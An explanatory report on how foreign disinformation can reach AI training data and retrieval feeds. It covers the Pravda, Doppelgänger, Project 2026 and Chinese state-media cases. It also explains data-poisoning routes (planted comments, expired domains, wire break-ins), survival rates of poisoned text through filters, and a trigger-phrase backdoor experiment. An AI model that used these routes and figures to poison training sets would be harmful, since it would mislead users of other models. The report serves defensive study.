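# Protecting AI training data and news feeds from foreign disinformation: provenance and integrity measures

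## What can be falsified, and by which routes

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web. Many chatbots also search the web or read a news agency's stories when answering. If someone plants a false statement in the training text or in these sources, a chatbot may repeat it to people who never visited the original page. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, judged in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that one network of propaganda sites, Pravda, probably exists mainly for machines to read.

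A *planted claim* is a false statement that someone deliberately puts where an AI system or a newsroom will take it in. Defences against planted claims rely on two ideas from record-keeping and computer security. *Provenance* is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. Data has *integrity* if nobody has altered it without authorisation since a given moment. Both are useful, but neither shows that a text is true.

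### From web page to answer

Most leading developers keep their training data secret, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the Allen Institute for AI's models with the data and code behind them. Its counts let an outsider follow a web page through every stage.

Collecting web text for training starts with a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each one. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, publishes a new crawl most months, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. The Olmo team used 104 of these crawls, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Software extracted the main text from each page and removed menus and markup, leaving 252.6 billion documents.

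Filtering removed most of them. The team dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, then anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier, trained on explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as examples of good text, then scored the rest for quality. The highest-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the final mix. Other developers filter in much the same way. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which documents a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models work with), mentions blocking "known malicious domains", which seems to refer to malware more than propaganda.

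No step in the Olmo sequence checks whether a sentence is true. A lie in clean English on a tidy page would pass, and if the page scored well, training might include it more than once. Deduplication gives some protection against bulk because it reduces thousands of word-for-word reposts to one, but it keeps genuinely reworded versions as separate documents.

The remaining text goes into *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts this text well. Olmo 3's mix came to 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from Common Crawl and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. A shorter stage followed on 100 billion selected tokens. Some of these were quiz-style questions and answers that software had generated from Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, so a false claim in a thread could, in principle, reappear as a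 quiz answer. *Post-training* then teaches the model to behave as an assistant, using example answers, comparisons between better and worse answers, and rewards for correct ones. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, notes that these later datasets are easier to influence because they are much smaller and narrower. They are also further from the open web, so an adversary who can only publish pages has less direct access to them.

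The last route is *retrieval*. When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents from the web or a database and gives them to the model to read before it answers. The model doesn't learn from this text, which stays in its input only for that conversation. A chatbot with a search tool can read a page on the day it appears, whereas a page first published in January 2025 came too late for Olmo 3's web data. A claim planted for retrieval can therefore work at once, but only until the page drops out of the search results, while one planted for training can't take effect until the next model but may then stay for that model's lifetime.

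### News feeds

A news feed is a continuous stream of stories that computers can read automatically. The oldest kind is the agency wire. The Associated Press (AP), Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP) send reports to newspapers and broadcasters, which often run them with few changes. Publishers also put out feeds of their own stories for news apps, aggregators and search engines.

AI companies are now customers too. Mistral AI, the French developer of the chatbot Le Chat, has connected it to AFP's daily output of 2,300 stories in six languages. Meta agreed to use Reuters stories for real-time answers about current events, as Fischer (2024) reported in *Meta strikes multi-year AI deal with Reuters*. OpenAI's contract with News Corp covers archived articles as well as current ones, according to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024). CNN signed a multiyear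 deal with Google in October 2026, according to Sicurella (2026) in *CNN signs AI partnership with Google to license its content*. The following month, Anthropic made its first payment to a news publisher, the AP, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. Some deals settle lawsuits, including the one that ended the Brazilian newspaper *Folha*'s case against OpenAI, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*.

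A licensed feed helps defenders because they know where every story came from and whom to contact when one is wrong. But it also concentrates the risk, because one bad item on a wire reaches hundreds of newsrooms and several chatbots without anyone making a further decision.

### One false claim, four routes

Suppose a hostile government wants people to believe that fuel from an allied naval base has contaminated the drinking water of Halvik, a port town, and that the council has hidden it. (Town and story are both invented.)

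The simplest route is to publish the false story on a site the attacker controls. A contractor registers a domain that sounds like a local paper, the *Halvik Courier*, and posts the story there. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, describes a Russian network called CopyCop that expanded that year into Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A crawler still has to collect the story. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examines tools that feed junk text to AI crawlers, notes that such text can enter a pretraining corpus only if a crawler fetches and stores it, and checks whether this has happened by searching Common Crawl's index for the tools' pages. A developer can block the story at this stage with an exclusion list that names the *Courier*'s domain or an allow-list that omits it. But an exclusion list helps only after somebody has identified the site, and the contractor can register another.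 Checking the page for tampering doesn't help, because the page is exactly what its owner published.

Alternatively, the contractor writes on pages that belong to other people: an encyclopedia entry about Halvik, a paid press release that partner sites reprint, comments under articles about the port. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how far comments would get. They scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid harming live sites, they swapped planted comments into saved copies and ran the copies through extraction and filtering steps like those behind Olmo 3. Extraction kept the comment in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far also survived the filters. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends in the training set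 is the product of the three:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%.

Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool. The comparison overstates the attacker's reach, because it assumes an attempt on every page in the crawl and counts any page with comments as open, even if commenting requires a login or is moderated. Their result for advertisements is more useful to a defender because it shows that one route fails completely, since the content of automated advertisements does not appear in the plain text that such pipelines extract.

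Exclusion lists do little against planted comments, since few developers will drop a respectable newspaper because of its reader comments. Moderation by the host site, text extraction that discards comments, and screening of individual documents could work instead. Encyclopedias are also vulnerable to well-timed edits. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025), a group of American, Australian, British and New Zealand security services, warn that Wikipedia releases copies of itself at known times, so someone can plant an edit just before a copy is made, when volunteers no longer have time to undo it. They recommend holding edits for review before each release.

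A contractor can also wait until somebody has vouched for the data and then change it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the pages afresh. Whoever takes over a listed address, for example by buying an expired domain, can replace a harmless page with the Halvik story. An insider can also edit the copy in the developer's own storage. Integrity controls are designed to detect such changes. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any part of the file changes. If the curator recorded a hash for each page, the downloader can check the pages against those hashes and discard any that were altered. A *digital signature* is a cryptographic mark that also shows that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this content. Neither protects data before it is hashed or signed, and the NSA, CISA and partner agencies concede that ordinary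 crawled pages have no original curated version to hash.

The last route is a break-in at a news organisation. The Halvik story now goes out on a real agency's wire, perhaps under a real reporter's name, to newsrooms and to every chatbot licensed to use the feed. It passes an allow-list because the agency is on the list, and it matches the hash made at publication. Its signature may also be valid, if the intruder has taken over an account that can sign. The agency could stop the story before release by protecting its accounts and requiring a second person's approval. After release, it could send a withdrawal notice to all its customers, which would let a search index remove the story but would not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it.

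### Origin, integrity and truth

The four routes are distinct because a reader can ask three separate questions about any text: who issued it, whether it has changed since, and whether its claims are true. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Text | Is the origin established? | Is it unaltered? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State broadcaster's signed article repeating the Halvik claim | Yes | Yes | No |
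| Anonymous Halvik resident's unsigned blog post with accurate water tests | No | Nobody can show it | Yes |
| Story an intruder published through an agency's account | Apparently, but wrongly | Yes, since publication | No |
| Accurate agency report that someone rewrote inside a dataset | Yes, for the original | No | Not any more |

A system that admitted only signed, unaltered text would accept the first row and reject the second. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies acknowledge that *content credentials*, signed records of origin and editing attached to media files, give context but do not settle whether the content is true. Yet to counter disinformation in training data, they recommend provenance checks to help ensure "that only accurate and reliable data is used". That works only as far as a source's past accuracy predicts its next article, and somebody must first judge that past accuracy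 without help from cryptography.

### Planted claims, slant, backdoors and mistakes

*Data poisoning* means deliberately adding or changing training data to affect what a model does or says. The Halvik story is data poisoning if its publisher means it for a training set, but not if it is there only for a chatbot's search tool to find. Writers often use the term more broadly. Hershkovitz, for example, defines poisoning as an attack on the training phase but elsewhere includes tampering with the repositories from which systems retrieve.

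Much of the technical literature on poisoning concerns *backdoors*, where the model learns a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as an odd phrase. The attacker wants the model to seem normal to everyone else. But someone who plants the Halvik claim wants it to come up whenever anyone asks about the town's water, so testers have a fair chance of finding it by asking about the water too.

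State slant is harder to identify because every report can be true. A government's broadcaster can choose true stories about Halvik that embarrass the council and leave out the rest. A model that learns from a lot of this coverage may become biased, but a fact-checker has no false sentence to remove. An honest error, such as a reporter confusing two towns, does produce a false sentence, and it can match a planted one word for word. Software can remove both without telling them apart, but anyone who accuses a government needs to know whether the falsehood was deliberate.

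The American Sunlight Project coined *LLM grooming* in 2025 for publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb or retrieve it. Ordinary businesses also tune their pages for search engines and now for chatbots. The American Sunlight Project says the difference is malign intent, which again is not visible in the page. A competing explanation for false answers is the *data void*, a topic on which few or no reliable sources exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined that term in 2018 for search queries that turn up little or nothing, according to *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2019). *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit of four chatbots in April 2025, found that they cited Pravda sites almost only in reply to very narrow questions that mainstream outlets had not covered, and attributed this to data voids. The two explanations overlap more than the title suggests,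 because a hostile publisher can choose subjects that reliable outlets have not covered. If no reliable outlet has written about Halvik's water, the *Courier* needs very few pages to dominate the subject.

*Laundering* is the passing of a claim through reposts, other outlets or a model's own words until its origin is no longer visible. Some sites do little else. Pravda, for example, writes nothing of its own and republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project distinguishes intentional laundering, as when an allied outlet cites the network as reputable, from unknowing laundering, as when a prominent person passes the story on. Once a real regional paper has written that "reports suggest" a leak at Halvik, a provenance record for that article accurately identifies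 the paper as its publisher but doesn't show where the paper got the claim.

### Who counts as foreign

Whether the *Courier*'s story is foreign depends on who was behind it, not on its text. Recorded Future (2024) tied CopyCop to Russia through servers located there, known Russian influence actors who amplified its content, and methods that increasingly resembled those of other Russian operations. Investigators had to gather this evidence about people and infrastructure, and each piece would be weak alone, since anyone can rent a server abroad, for example. An operator's nationality doesn't settle the question either. Euromaidan Press' *Putin's trolls return with AI-powered media fakes* (2025) links the network both to a former Florida sheriff's deputy and to Russia's military intelligence agency. An American's website is part of a foreign operation if the agency directs or pays for the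 work, but the same content would be domestic if he published it on his own initiative.

Hashes, signatures and quality classifiers cannot show who is paying for false content, and the culprits may not be states. Hershkovitz lists criminals, corporate competitors and insiders among those who could plausibly corrupt the data, and calls attribution an open research problem. The tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild* come from people who object to AI itself. A developer who wants to keep out foreign operations specifically, rather than all planted falsehoods, therefore depends on outside investigators to identify them and publish the names quickly.

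## What foreign actors have already placed in training data

Claims that Russia or China has "poisoned" AI usually combine three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether someone intended a text to reach AI systems, and the best evidence for that is their own planning documents. The second is whether the text entered training data. Researchers know it did if a model reproduces it, and finding it in a public archive shows at least that it could have. The third is whether the text changed how a model answers ordinary questions. Testing that requires an experiment, ideally one comparing two models that differ only in whether their training data included the text.

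None of the main cases known by December 2026 has strong evidence on all three.

| Case | Did anyone mean it to reach AI? | Did it enter training data? | Did it change a model's answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda, a network of sites that copy Russian media | Probably, judging by volume and design | It is in Common Crawl; no model tested | Not shown |
| Project 2026, a Russian contractor's plan for imitation reference sites | Yes, in leaked plans | Not shown | Not shown |
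| Doppelgänger, fake news sites run by the same contractor | Not shown for these pages | It is in Common Crawl; one model could not recite it | Not shown |
| Glassbridge, sites run by Chinese PR firms | Not shown | Articles no, a press release yes | Not shown |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |
| News that the Chinese state scripts or selects | Probably not | Yes | Yes in an experiment, probably in commercial models |

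### Pravda: fifteen million copied articles

VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed Pravda in February 2024. The agency called the network Portal Kombat and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT firm in occupied Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. By 28 October 2026, the network had published at least 15.0 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network. CheckFirst counted about 18,000 new articles a day in the preceding month, close to the 2025 average.

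Pravda copies most of its material from Telegram channels and the Russian state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti. Much of it is machine-translated, so simple deduplication doesn't recognise the copies. The copying also makes Pravda's influence harder to trace, because a model that repeats one of these claims may have learned it from TASS's own site or the original Telegram channels.

The evidence of intent is circumstantial. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls it almost certain that the network aims to shape chatbots' answers. It cites the English-language site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers where they may go, and its sitemap, which lists pages for them to fetch. But any publisher that wants Google to find its pages sets up the same files, and a contractor whose client pays by the article might publish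 a similar volume of articles. Nobody has published planning papers from TigerWeb that would show which explanation is right.

Common Crawl's index gives firmer evidence that Pravda articles have entered at least its archive. The whole archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to rate the domain as more valuable. Still, the site was adding pages much faster than Common Crawl was saving them. Even if all 40,000 were in one monthly crawl of two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

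DFRLab's count of Pravda pages in web crawls doesn't establish its conclusion that "LLM training data has already been compromised", because each developer decides which crawls to use and what to filter out. Olmo 3's web data stops at the end of 2024, when Pravda pages had only begun to appear in large numbers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers blocked the network's domains. Most companies don't disclose whether they trained on the 2025 crawls without such a block. DFRLab predicts that the pages will skew future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less competing text.

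Pravda content can also reach training data through Wikipedia. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to Pravda-affiliated sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages, according to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025). Nearly four-fifths were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and 133 were in English. A dataset that includes these pages takes in the sentences volunteers wrote from the linked articles, though not the articles themselves. An exclusion list that names every Pravda domain would miss those sentences because they appear on Wikipedia.

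The harm these links do is unclear. Most of them pointed to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site, and many of the pages were biographies or chronologies of the war. Some editors may have just wanted a source for a local event. DFRLab interprets the overlap between language editions as a sign of coordination, but it doesn't identify who added the links or count how many of the sentences citing them are false. In the same investigation, ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini displayed Pravda material without warning users. All four can search the web while answering, so this is evidence about retrieval rather than training.

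### What one model could recite

DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that Meta released for anyone to download, to find out whether archived propaganda had reached a finished model. "Base" means that the model had only been through pretraining, so it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training hides much of what a model would otherwise recite. The testers entered the opening sentence of a known article and compared the model's continuation with the rest of the article. A long, nearly word-for-word match is very unlikely to be luck, so it shows that the article or a copy of it was in the training data.

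This test could not work for Pravda because Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles and nearly a year before Common Crawl began to save them in quantity. The audit therefore gives no evidence either way on whether any model has learned Pravda text. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 because developers release few base models of that size, and it acknowledges that the model was about two generations behind the leading systems.

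In January 2023 RT published an article that repeated a Kremlin falsehood about US-Ukrainian biological laboratories, and Common Crawl saved the page at least 17 times that year. When given the first sentence, Llama reproduced the rest almost verbatim, which is good evidence that the text passed Meta's filters and entered the training data. But RT writes for human readers, and nothing in the audit suggests that it published this article for machines. The completion test also does not measure how Llama would answer a question about the story. A model can continue the article from its first sentence and still call the story false when someone asks about it.

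The result was the opposite for Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that passes off invented stories as the work of real Western outlets. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites, Reliable Russian News, during 2023, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the text. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages don't always end up in training data, and Meta's filters may have removed these ones. However, while reproducing a text is strong evidence that a model trained on it, failing to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the model didn't, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly passages that appear repeatedly. Llama could therefore have trained on Reliable Russian News and still failed the test.

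A completion test also checks for particular wording, so it can miss a claim that has been reworded. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) traces an invented story about a yacht for Ukraine's president. The story appeared in the Russian tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and on a fake American news site in late 2023, and within weeks Republican politicians in Washington were repeating it. News reports about those politicians could have brought the claim into training data even if every crawler had skipped the fake site.

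Google's threat analysts used the name Glassbridge in 2024 for a group of Chinese PR firms whose websites present state media under other brands. The text of their articles didn't get into Common Crawl's archive because the pages arrive nearly empty, and a script fills in the text once a browser runs it. Common Crawl's bot downloads the pages but doesn't run scripts. DFRLab opened several of the archived copies and found no article text in any of them.

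The same sites also carry paid press releases, which load without a script, and Common Crawl did save those. Llama could reproduce, almost verbatim, a release in which the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. It also reproduced phone numbers and web addresses from announcements by firms linked to Glassbridge. DFRLab credits its screenshot of the CGTN release to PR Newswire, a mainstream distribution service, so the model may have learned the text there. The release is also publicity for a documentary rather than a planted falsehood. The result matters mainly because it shows that paid promotional text can pass a large developer's quality filters.

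DFRLab reports individual successes and failures but gives no overall success rate and no comparison with ordinary news articles. Its broader warning also relies on a separate finding that 250 malicious documents can compromise a model, which is different from a model picking up a news story.

### Project 2026: plans and results

The Social Design Agency, the Moscow contractor behind Doppelgänger, has expressed interest in AI in writing. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 of the agency's leaked files, dated between May 2023 and April 2026. The files came from a communications platform that agency and Kremlin employees shared, according to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*. Most lack the agency's logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the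 files were genuine. Bloomberg also used historical internet records to confirm that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all at one Russian address.

One proposal, Project 2026, describes a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and sham think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. A planning document for Germany, dated 15 January, sets monthly targets of editing 100 articles aimed at search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Baker and Bengani don't explain what training a platform would involve. The agency can't retrain somebody else's chatbot, so it may have meant publishing pages for crawlers, or pasting articles into conversations, which would usually have little effect. Still, no other case offers such direct evidence of intent.

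There is much less evidence of results. The German document says 200,000 pages had already been created but doesn't name the sites, so outsiders can't check the figure or look for the pages in Common Crawl. A proposal for Armenia, dated 14 April, called for a Wikipedia clone that would attribute invented crimes to a leading politician and reach 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Bloomberg found three sites that fit the description, with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia articles on Armenia. They were registered in January, three months before the date on the proposal, so they may belong to an earlier phase or to a related group. One used a hosting company with an office in Turkey, where the proposal said the project should be hosted to hide Russian involvement. The provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after the prime minister, whom Russian operators had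 repeatedly smeared, decisively won an election.

Nobody has reported finding text from any of these reference sites in a training set. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubted that the sites could last, since a copy of Wikipedia goes stale without a large body of editors. That matters for human readers, but a crawler needs to visit only once. Deduplication may still discard stale copies of Wikipedia articles.

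The agency's figures warrant particular caution because it uses them to impress its clients. One internal assessment credits a false story about apartments in Dubai with 86 million views, 10 million of them from 19 people it calls "project contractors". Lyndell, working from hacked correspondence, describes a folder of press coverage that staff had compiled for Russia's Presidential Administration, including articles that debunked the agency's fakes. Lyndell judges that the team has had more failures than successes. The agency's target of six AI platforms a month may, like the folder, have been meant to impress clients.

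### Chinese state media, from archive to answers

The best evidence that a government's text has changed models comes from China and concerns ordinary newspapers. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues report six linked studies. They began with 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to central government scripts and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the official thought of Xi Jinping. They call the combined set "state-coordinated media".

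In their first study, the researchers looked for this material in the roughly 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. They counted every run of five words in each document and compared the counts using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no such run and 1 when their counts match exactly. They treated a score of at least 0.2 as a match. The threshold was low because web pages surround an article with menus and advertisements, which lower the score. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword.

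Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest came from other sites that had copied or quoted the material. A developer who blocked the websites of Xinhua and every Chinese ministry would therefore have kept most of the matching documents.

The second study tested commercial models, whose training data is secret, by checking whether they could complete phrases from memory. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's ending came within a set edit distance of the original, which allows for small differences such as punctuation. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as many as they did of the ordinary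 ones. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so lucky guesses at formulaic official language are unlikely to explain the result.

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data themselves. They further pretrained copies of Llama 2 13B, a small open model trained on very little Chinese text, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web text. They then trained every copy to follow instructions using the same English examples, and asked 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the answer of a model without the extra pretraining.

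After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. After 64,000, it answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country, while the copy trained on general web text still called it an autocratic state. Unscripted state-controlled news had a smaller effect. General Chinese text also shifted answers in the government's favour, though less strongly, so some of the shift comes from training on more Chinese text of any kind.

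The experiment doesn't establish how many articles a propagandist would need. Its 6,400 documents were the last text the model was trained on before it learned to follow instructions, and models tend to retain recent text better than earlier text. They were also almost the only Chinese text in its training, whereas in a commercial model they would be among hundreds of millions of other Chinese documents. The 80% figure measures how often one answer beat another, but not by how much. Waight and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the mechanism is plausible, and they obtained similar results with Llama 3.1.

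If commercial models have learned from the same material, the influence should be strongest in Chinese, so the fourth study asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared the translated answers without knowing the original language of each. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% for questions unrelated to China. When AI models judged the answers, the gap also appeared in those from GPT-4o and two Claude models. GPT-4o and Claude Opus each graded their own answers, but correcting the scores against human labels changed little. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

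The sixth study went beyond China to cover 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Models gave answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English, mainly in countries with less press freedom. In countries with a free press, the difference was small or the English answers were slightly more favorable.

### What caused the difference

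The Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country audit are correlational, since nobody trained a second GPT-4o without state media to see whether the gap would disappear. People who write in Chinese may be warmer about China for reasons unrelated to state media, and a company may put less effort into post-training in Chinese than in English. Countries with more press freedom also tend to be richer and to have more independent text online. Waight and colleagues addressed some of these alternatives. When they asked about the United States and China in the 37 languages, the link with press freedom did not appear, so the link isn't simply due to models being more polite in the languages of countries with less press freedom. They concede that no single study is decisive but argue that state control of the media explains all six results better than any other explanation does.

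The Llama experiment shows that scripted articles can slant a model's output, and the recitation test shows that commercial models were very probably trained on them. It is unknown how much of the slant in ChatGPT comes from these articles and how much comes from everything else written under censorship. Censorship also removes criticism that a model might have learned from, and a search for copied phrases can't detect that missing text.

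The models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so Messing, a co-author, repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of them still answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across countries, lower press freedom was associated with more pro-government answers (correlation −0.89). Messing also reports that the newer models had memorised far more state phrases than the older ones.

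The rise in memorisation is hard to measure because the test method changed. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's companion site, the newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens, against 64 before. The scoring software accepted a match anywhere in the answer, so longer answers had more chances to match. The researchers had reason to make these changes, since newer models often add a preamble, and they rescored the old answers under the new rule. But they did not collect new answers from the old models, so some of the apparent increase may come from the change in method.

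Refusals also complicate the comparison between countries. *Cross-National Audit* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, declined to answer 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 declined 2.5%. The replication leaves out refused questions. Comparing a model's answers across languages can also miss slant that appears in both. *Cross-Model Audit* explains that DeepSeek favours China in both Chinese and English, so the gap between its answers is small. A test that measured only this gap would rank DeepSeek among the most balanced models, even though it is one of the most slanted.

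### State media and planted falsehoods

Chinese editors printed the government's scripts for Chinese readers, in many cases years before chatbots existed. Waight and colleagues believe that the resulting influence on AI has so far been indirect and unintentional. The organisers of Project 2026, by contrast, listed AI platforms among their targets. Scripted articles also differ from planted false claims, since an article about a party congress can slant a model without containing a false sentence.

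Pages from overt state media are also far more common than pages from covert networks. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb, a large filtered dataset drawn from Common Crawl, for the websites of state-run and public broadcasters, newspapers and agencies. They found 8.26 million English pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times as many as the Pravda pages that DFRLab counted in the raw archive. The two counts cover different periods, and FineWeb can include the same article from several crawls, but the gap is too large for either problem to matter much.

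State media of all kinds make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl. The share is much higher in smaller languages, such as Uyghur (17.8%) and Belarusian (7.8%), where most of those pages come from government-controlled outlets. A high share isn't always a sign of propaganda, since the 7.7% in Norwegian Nynorsk comes entirely from an independent public broadcaster. The "controlled" label also doesn't mean that an outlet's content is false. The classification that Li and colleagues used applies it to Al Jazeera and, since 2025, to Voice of America.

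Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last steep part of that rise, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent broadcasters began to block AI crawlers and the number of their pages fell several-fold, while the controlled outlets mostly stayed open to them. Extra propaganda contributed little.

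## Estimating how much planted text changes a model

To judge the danger from hostile pages in a web crawl, a developer needs to estimate how much of their text will get through the filters into the training corpus and how much that amount can change a model's answers. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in separate experiments and on different kinds of planted text. The most quoted result, that 250 documents can compromise a large model, comes from an experiment in which models learned to produce gibberish after a secret phrase. It is a poor guide to how planted false news would affect a model.

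### How many planted comments survive

Graf and colleagues call their method for following planted comments HalfLife. It splits the route into three steps and measures each step only on the pages that passed the one before. Multiplying the three rates therefore gives the chance that an attempt on a random crawled page ends in the training data:

These filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on earlier attempts, but this did not significantly improve survival. An attacker therefore gains little from better wording, but only because the claims in a comment hardly affect the filters' scores.

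To end up with 250 planted documents, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.00134). Only 3.4% of those pages have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 times. But many sites require an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) accepted posts without one. If the attacker can use only those pages, the chance of success per page falls to 0.03% and the number of pages to try rises to about 820,000.

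The estimate also leaves out the chance that moderators will delete a comment before a crawler visits the page. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) counts 2.29 billion pages, 636 million of them at addresses the crawler had never visited. The other 72% had appeared in an earlier crawl, but a given page may not appear in the next one. Comments also don't succeed or fail independently of each other. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so one improvement to its spam protection could remove most of a campaign at once.

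Some developers also have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of the rewritten pages, while random characters survived in 1.2%. Rephrasing is therefore much less likely to accidentally remove a falsehood written in fluent prose than to remove the gibberish used in the best-known poisoning experiments.

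Advertisements fail at the extraction step because their slots are filled by scripts, which Common Crawl doesn't run. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its files. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most of the advertisements appeared in frames that the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. About 6% of the slots put text into the page, but it consisted of links that Google generates when no advertisement fills the space, and stray fragments of code. Because the middle factor is zero, buying more advertisements doesn't help an attacker. The result doesn't extend to sponsored articles, which publishers place in the page themselves.

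### A trigger phrase and 250 documents

The second estimate, of what a given amount of planted text does, usually starts from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half were smaller models that trained on half or twice as many tokens per parameter.

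The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. After training, the team gave the models 300 prompts with the trigger attached and measured the perplexity of the output, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size.

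The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the effect was about the same. Souly and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training text. They found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again when they poisoned the examples used for post-training. If they are right, adding more clean text does not weaken this kind of attack.

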